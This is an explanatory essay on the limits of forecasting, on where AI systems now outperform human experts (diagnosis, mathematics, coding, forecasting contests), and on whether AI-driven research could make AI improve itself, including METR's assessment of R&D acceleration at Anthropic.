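### Error that nobody can remove

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of q. Contests often score such a forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true chance is p, the expected score is

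p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster who learns more can bring q closer to p, which shrinks the second term toward zero. The first term, the irreducible error, doesn't depend on the forecast. The lowest possible expected error is 0.25 when the true chance is 50 percent and 0.09 when it is 90 percent.

The true chance depends on what anyone can find out in time. A new poll might move a candidate's chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent, which lowers the minimum expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16. New facts can lower the minimum, while better reasoning about the old facts only brings a forecaster closer to it.

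### Chaos

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement error e₀ doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, the forecast lasts for

t = d × log₂(E / e₀) days.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and start at a thousandth of the size that would ruin it. The forecast is useful for log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another 10 doublings, extending the forecast to 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 60. Better instruments may help even less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in whole storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that this could limit any forecast to two or three weeks, however good the instruments.

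Wide reading can help a forecaster improve their equations, but it can't improve the measurements taken this morning. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concludes that the growth of uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. Sotala (2016) quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and accepts that the limits are real, but sees no sign that people are close to them.

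### Where experience produces skill

Some professions seem to run into limits much sooner than others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers agreed that experts perform well or badly:

- **Well:** weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
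- **Badly:** clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions officers, court judges, behavioural researchers, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers, lie-detector examiners, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.

Most of the first group judge physical things or work within fixed rules, and most of the second group judge people. The groups also differ in how often they repeat a task and get feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst faces a new kind of case each time and may never find out whether the analysis was right.

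Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition only in a regular field, and only with enough practice and feedback. They considered a field regular, or high in validity, when signs that anyone can check are reliably linked to what happens next or to how well a given action will work. They rated the validity of medicine and firefighting fairly high, and that of long-term political forecasts and individual share prices close to zero. Poker has high validity because a good player wins more often, even though they can lose any hand. To show why long-term political forecasting fails, they imagined that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

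AI can sometimes make up for missing feedback. A parole officer may never hear what happened to most of the people he released, but court records cover nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from simple statistical rules, and found that the rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Some of the experts on Shanteau's second list were therefore doing worse than the evidence allowed. But more records won't improve predictions when the outcome has no stable relationship to the information in them.

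### Are people already near the limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks people are fairly close to the upper limit of intelligence. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Roughly, it measures how efficiently a mind turns information into the ability to handle something new, and it has a maximum because no mind can get more out of information than it contains. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He grants that individuals are not quite at the limit, and that machines are faster and remember more, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

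Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction that is easier to test, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They are most confident of this when the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think people are already near the irreducible error in many other real tasks too.

Sotala also uses forecasting research to argue that there is room to do better than people do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political predictions for years and found that specialists did little better than chance. He then ran tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, who predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The superforecasters had no finer measurements of the world, so chaos can't have held the others back. Sotala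 adds that people can usually follow only about three causes through six steps when they imagine how a situation will unfold, while computer models handle thousands of variables.

This shows that ordinary forecasters had room to improve, but not that superforecasters do. A more informative result is that, at the end of the first year, teams' Brier scores were 0.025 to 0.05 better than those of individuals with comparable training (on the scale used here, where the worst score is 1). The individuals must therefore have been some way short of the best possible forecasts. It is harder to say whether good teams were too.

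Noah Smith suspects that AI could find patterns that no team of people would. He calls them "cloud laws", which are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. Human language seems to follow such laws, and he wonders whether economies, societies, plasmas and turbulent air do too. Adding more people doesn't help, because they have to put a pattern into words before they can share it, while a model can use the whole pattern without simplifying it.

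Weather forecasting gives this idea some support. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of weather data, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90 percent of the measures they tested, without using the equations of physics. Its forecasts still became less accurate with each day ahead. Politics may be harder to forecast, because there are far fewer past elections to learn from than days of weather.

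### AI systems against the best forecasters

Earlier reports that AI had matched superforecasters mostly used questions whose answers were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* points out that these answers can leak into a model's training data or search results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about the future. Some of its questions come from databases, for example on share prices or armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

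Its index equals 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) gives the scores as of the autumn in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
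| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

In spring 2026, the best AI systems trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would tie in November. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several systems. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

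The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered 200 questions. The institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

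Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this for all 527 forecasters on the site. On market questions, 442 of them did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the few that would do so by luck among so many. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, but the test gives no clear evidence that either can improve on the market.

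Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a more direct contest. In early 2026, ten of its best human forecasters, the "Pros", answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The AI systems, or bots, had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the Pros' answers into one forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

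100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability of it).

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That score is equivalent to giving the right answer a 79 percent chance when the Pros gave it 80 percent. A year earlier the bots had scored −20, equivalent to giving it about 65 percent when the Pros gave it 80. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer round, practically a tie. But the four highest individual scores all belonged to Pros.

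Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In the spring cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second and a bot came third (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In late August, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company behind the spring's third-placed bot, regards the cup as closer to an exhibition match than a strict test.

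De Neufville used to think that AI's weaker judgment would hold it back, but he now thinks that people often rely on judgment because proper research would take too long. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It can then base almost every part of the forecast on how often similar things have happened before. In forecasting, broad access to recorded knowledge seems to have made up for much of what models lack in experience. It makes good forecasts much cheaper and faster, even if it never makes models more accurate than the best people.

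### How the prediction has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AI has not had a statistically clear lead over a team of top human forecasters on geopolitical questions in any of these contests. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list in July, but that list covers only the database questions, where looking up many figures helps most.

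Elections, their own example, remain largely untested. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races from the day before the vote, but included no AI system. Superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, and would have stayed ahead whoever won the undecided race in Alaska. This suggests that market prices could be somewhat more accurate, but 16 races on one night are weak evidence because a national swing affects many of them at once.

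Some companies claim their AI systems already do much better than the market. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them. But people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences, so we would expect to hear a few such stories even if most systems did no better than chance.

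We can't tell from the near-tie whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the reason. AI should catch up with people and then stop improving if people are close to the limit, or keep improving if they aren't, and either would look like a tie around now. The bots' small gain between spring and summer could easily be chance, so it doesn't help decide between the two explanations. If models keep improving at other tasks for another year or two while the Metaculus score stays near zero, that would be good evidence of a limit.

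Forecasters could clearly still improve on at least one subject, AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one that year. A single surprise of that size proves little, but he says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year, and forecasters can correct an error that is consistently in the same direction. The experts he spoke to also thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

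Measuring the limit directly would require knowing an event's true probability, which is impossible for a one-time event such as an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can replay it from the same position many times. If one side wins 70 of 100 replays, its true probability of winning from that position is about 70 percent, and the best possible Brier score is about 0.21. The researchers could then measure how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

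## In which kinds of work do AI systems now outperform human experts?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In several other kinds of work, they score far higher than the people who took the same test. The significance of that gap depends on who those people were and what conditions they worked under.

### Reading a human baseline

Researchers compare an AI system with a human baseline, a group of people working under particular conditions, and choosing a different group can reverse the result. GPQA, a set of hard science questions from 2023, has two baselines. People who had or were finishing a doctorate in the question's field got 65 percent right. Equally educated people from other fields got about 34 percent, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The best model of the time got 39 percent, which was better than the people from other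 fields but much worse than the specialists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that later models passed the specialists within about a year.

Time limits can matter as much. Margondai and colleagues cite a test of research engineering in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents date from 2024, and current ones can work for much longer. But a short limit still favours whichever side works faster.

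Comparisons between AI systems and human experts vary in reliability. Some use tasks with a single answer that a computer can check, while others ask experts to compare two pieces of work, and the experts often disagree. It also matters who the AI is compared with. One family doctor is a poor comparison for diagnosing a rare disease, because patients don't normally rely on one family doctor for that. A model can also score well because it remembers material from its training. On one popular programming test, models could often name the faulty file from the bug report alone. They did this much less often on other projects, which suggests that they had seen the test's projects in training. Companies also run many of the best-known comparisons on their own products.

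### Diagnosing patients

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Most earlier medical models received all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO selects questions, orders tests and updates its diagnosis as the answers come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

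*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint of the study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the simulation. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system requests. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

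Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a second set of 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

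Physicians with references scored 14 points higher than physicians without them, while the system scored 61 points higher than the unaided physicians. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise comparable, access to references explains less than a quarter of the system's lead. Most of the lead must then come from what the system looks for or how it uses what it finds.

The physicians were generalists. For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. These physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case, and in practice they would have referred many of the patients to a specialist. The *Science* study did not test teams of specialists either.

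The hard cases came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft used consecutive cases, so it didn't pick the ones that suited its system, but the journal had chosen them for being difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the test doesn't penalize a system that always suspects something rare. In a family practice, such a system would send many healthy people for needless scans. The emergency cases only partly solve this problem. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), they follow patients from the emergency department to admission, so a hospital had judged all of them ill enough to stay.

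A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one. The model with the case file answers in clear clinical language and makes up a plausible test result if the file lacks one. Real patients forget things, and someone has to examine them to find signs, such as a tender abdomen, that a case file already records. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

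In another 2026 *Science* paper, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed physicians on some real emergency cases and on other diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). AI therefore seems to outperform generalists at diagnosis from written information. Choosing a treatment involves more than diagnosis. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person still has to weigh the patient's circumstances and answer for the outcome (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

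### Mathematics and software

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another.

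The available human comparison uses easier problems. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on a sample from FrontierMath's lower tiers. The average team solved about 19 percent of the problems, and the eight teams together solved about 35 percent. Hardly any mathematician could come near Astra's score on Tier 4, because the problems come from so many branches of mathematics. But each problem has an author who knew how to solve it, so the test alone doesn't prove that AI is better than the right specialist. The new results in algebra and computer science are better evidence, because specialists had been stuck on those problems.

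Programming has the same kind of automatic check, because a computer can run the code, but a project may still not want code that runs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a model's change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In the comparison that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its own Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1 percent. Without a human score, we can't tell whether a good programmer would do better, and maintainers reject plenty of human work. But the standard is clearly harder to meet than passing a set of tests. A maintainer also cares whether the change fits the program's design and will be easy to read in two years, and much of the knowledge needed to judge this isn't written down anywhere in the project.

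### Work taken from real jobs

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on producing finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and completed them. Other professionals then compared this work with a model's, without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that, in autumn 2025, the judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a figure of 83 percent for GPT-5.4. Margondai and colleagues caution that agreement among the judges was limited, and that estimates of the time and money saved leave out the work of specifying the task and checking the result.

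The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers completed for clients, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. In October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept for only 2.5 percent of the projects.

That score is far too old to describe today's agents. But it dates from the same autumn as the first GDPval results, so the difference between one project in forty and nearly half of the tasks must lie mostly in the tests. GDPval supplies the files and describes exactly what the client wants. A freelance project has more steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 20-step project with a probability of

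0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. Scores on long projects can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly.

### A data-science competition

Human decisions still made a difference in a ten-day competition in October 2025, described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026). The 17 challenges came from six industries and included predicting which patients would return to hospital and which insurance claims were fraudulent. The organisers generated the data and put some of the important information in images or documents outside the main table, so a standard method applied to the table alone would do poorly. An earlier dataset of this kind, for property insurance, required looking at pictures of the roofs.

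The 29 teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the organisers ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help. The best of these systems, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, would have come ninth.

The scoring makes that rank look better than it is. In each challenge, a team that came r-th among n entrants received

(n + 1 − r) / n

points, and a team that didn't enter received zero. A team that always finished in the middle of the entrants would average about 0.5. The best agent averaged 0.51. The median team averaged only 0.156, which suggests that many teams skipped challenges, while the agent attempted them all. Among the teams that actually entered a given challenge, the agent was about average.

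However, the agent had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. Some of the best teams' lead may therefore be due to having more time. According to Luo and colleagues, people contributed by working out why a model was failing, adding rules from their knowledge of the industry, and judging which model would hold up on new data. Several teams started with autonomous agents but switched to guiding the AI themselves.

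Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together beat either alone, but the competition supports only the comparison with AI alone, because no group had to work without AI. However, Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two did alone.

### Building theories

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) tested work that has no single right answer. The researchers asked 25 models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students which characteristics of an academic paper would predict whether it discussed racial or gender inequality, and asked them to propose a theory to explain the pattern. They then compared the predictions with a statistical analysis of a large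 set of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected from guessing.

| Task | Average model | Average person | Models pooled | People pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single characteristics | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single characteristics | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs of characteristics | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

The models' largest individual lead was on pairs, which had 78 possible combinations. On pairs for gender, both groups did little better than chance. Only 17 of the 73 people in the human group had published anything on racial or gender inequality, so the human baseline is weaker than the term "social scientists" suggests.

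People gained more than models did when the researchers pooled their predictions. On single characteristics for race, this put them clearly ahead, even in crowds of equal size. The differences between the pooled scores on the other two tasks could be chance. Pooling works because different mistakes partly cancel. For ordinary numerical guesses the relationship is exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

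If two people guess 8 and 14 and the truth is 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average of their guesses is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Averaging reduces the error by 9, the square of each guess's distance from 11. The models' predictions were closer together, so averaging them reduced the error less.

Independent raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the AI-written ones, which were more elaborate. But the extra detail wasn't associated with better predictions. The models were also more likely to revise a theory after seeing the results, while people revised theirs depending on how wrong their predictions had been.

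### What predicts a lead

AI systems most clearly outperform human experts when the relevant information is in text or files and a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking helps because developers can use it in training and the system can often test its own attempts. The advantage is less certain when the task is long or when success depends on a client's or maintainer's unstated wishes.

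AgentDS is less of an exception to this pattern than it appears. Its data were all in files and a computer marked every entry, but the agents had little time to learn from their marks and had to realise that a photograph or a document held the missing information. The theory-building study is an exception in the other direction, because models did well on an open-ended task, but even there their largest lead was on a part with a numerical answer and many combinations to consider.

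It is harder to say whether AI leads because it knows many fields or because it knows each one better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard medical cases fall evenly into ten specialties. A specialist solves 90 percent of the cases in her own specialty and 30 percent of the others, so on the full set she scores

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36 percent.

If ten specialists each solve 90 percent of cases in their own specialty and 30 percent in the others, an AI system that solves 80 percent in every specialty will easily beat any one of them on a set of cases drawn evenly from all ten. Each specialist will still beat it in their own specialty. A hospital that sent every patient to the right specialist would solve 90 percent of cases. If it sent one patient in five to the wrong specialist, it would solve 78 percent, slightly fewer than the AI system. Breadth can therefore be very useful even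 in a system that is never the best in any one field, because someone has to work out which field a problem belongs to.

The MAI-DxO study included no specialists, so it can't show whether the system's lead came from breadth or depth. Nori and colleagues believe that their system combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master such a range of cases. Breadth probably accounts for much of the lead, since it shrank from 47 points on the journal's cases to 33 on the more typical ones. But depth must contribute in some fields, because OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on written questions in their own specialties, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 went deeper than any specialist had gone.

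Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard found in April 2026 that AI models were worse at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's first symptoms than at naming the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) reports that the models tended to settle on one answer too early. This suggests that wide knowledge and written information are not enough for the early stage of diagnosis. However, some of the models were old, including GPT-4o, and the result compares two stages of the models' work. Physicians may also find the early stage harder. epocrates considers o1's second opinions especially useful early on, when doctors have little information.

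Still, the finding shows that a model can contain information about a disease and fail to consider it as a diagnosis. MAI-DxO's designers tried to correct this by having one model play several doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. In one case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 alone focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. When o3 played the panel of doctors, the system considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis at a cost of $795.

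## Does the lead over human experts grow by itself?

Within a few years, AI systems went from well behind human experts to ahead of them on many written tests, and people did most of the research behind that progress. If AI systems take over this research, a process called self-improvement, their lead could keep growing with little further human effort.

In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine that is better than people at designing machines builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Good concluded that people would need to invent only the first such machine.

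He left out how long each generation takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. If each later one instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first six will take 63 years. Every machine is better than its predecessor in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion.

### A condition for runaway growth

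Economists who study research have a formula that separates the two cases. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. If A doubles, the same computing does twice as much. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more computers.

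If AI does the research, R no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

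| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the first case, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which is impossible, so progress must hit some limit before then. In the second case, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. Even then, progress could jump when AI first takes over the research, because R might suddenly become much larger.

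Researchers estimate λ/β from the history of software. If growth is steady and software doubles 1.4 times while research effort doubles once, the ratio is 1.4. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in 2025 and thought the ratio was more likely than not above 1. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. That range includes both columns of the table, so we can't tell from the history of software which one AI will follow.

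### What could slow the loop

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that R is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI labour grows with A but the stock of chips stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and the condition for explosive growth becomes λ/(2β) > 1. If λ/β is 1.5, then λ/(2β) is only 0.75, so growth slows instead of becoming explosive.

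A central disagreement is therefore how far labour can replace experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers arguing that a shortage of computing could dampen the acceleration. In one of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies and got opposite answers under two reasonable assumptions. They found that labour could easily replace computing if small experiments are informative, but hardly at all if experiments have to keep pace with the size of the leading models.

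The formula already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, though the doublings still came on schedule. AI could provide an 18-fold increase in research labour much faster than hiring did. But β may not stay constant, and it would rise steeply if software approached a physical or mathematical limit.

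Another obstacle is that nobody can automatically score some parts of research. A computer can tell whether a program runs faster, but not whether a research question is worth six months of work or whether a disappointing first result means an idea is wrong. Developers can't easily train a model on such decisions. If AI is bad at them, people will still have to make them, so R won't rise in proportion to A.

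### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

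METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data included models that Anthropic had not released. METR saw their scores but didn't ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The unreleased models affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace.

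Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with a clear specification about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

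METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

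Acceleration alone doesn't show that there is a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason before answering. AI was doing little of the research at that time. METR's 80 percent guess is therefore at least as important as its 1.9 figure, and outsiders have much less evidence for checking it.

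Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to keep competitors from using the details to speed up their own work. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among what METR saw but couldn't describe. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be one of the most important findings in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

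METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with METR's own tests of public models.

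Anthropic's public account in August was slightly more reassuring than the one it gave METR. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

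### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
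2. Better software comes from labour and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra thinks the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

This is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. Such reports deserve caution because, in a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have got better at judging their own speed.

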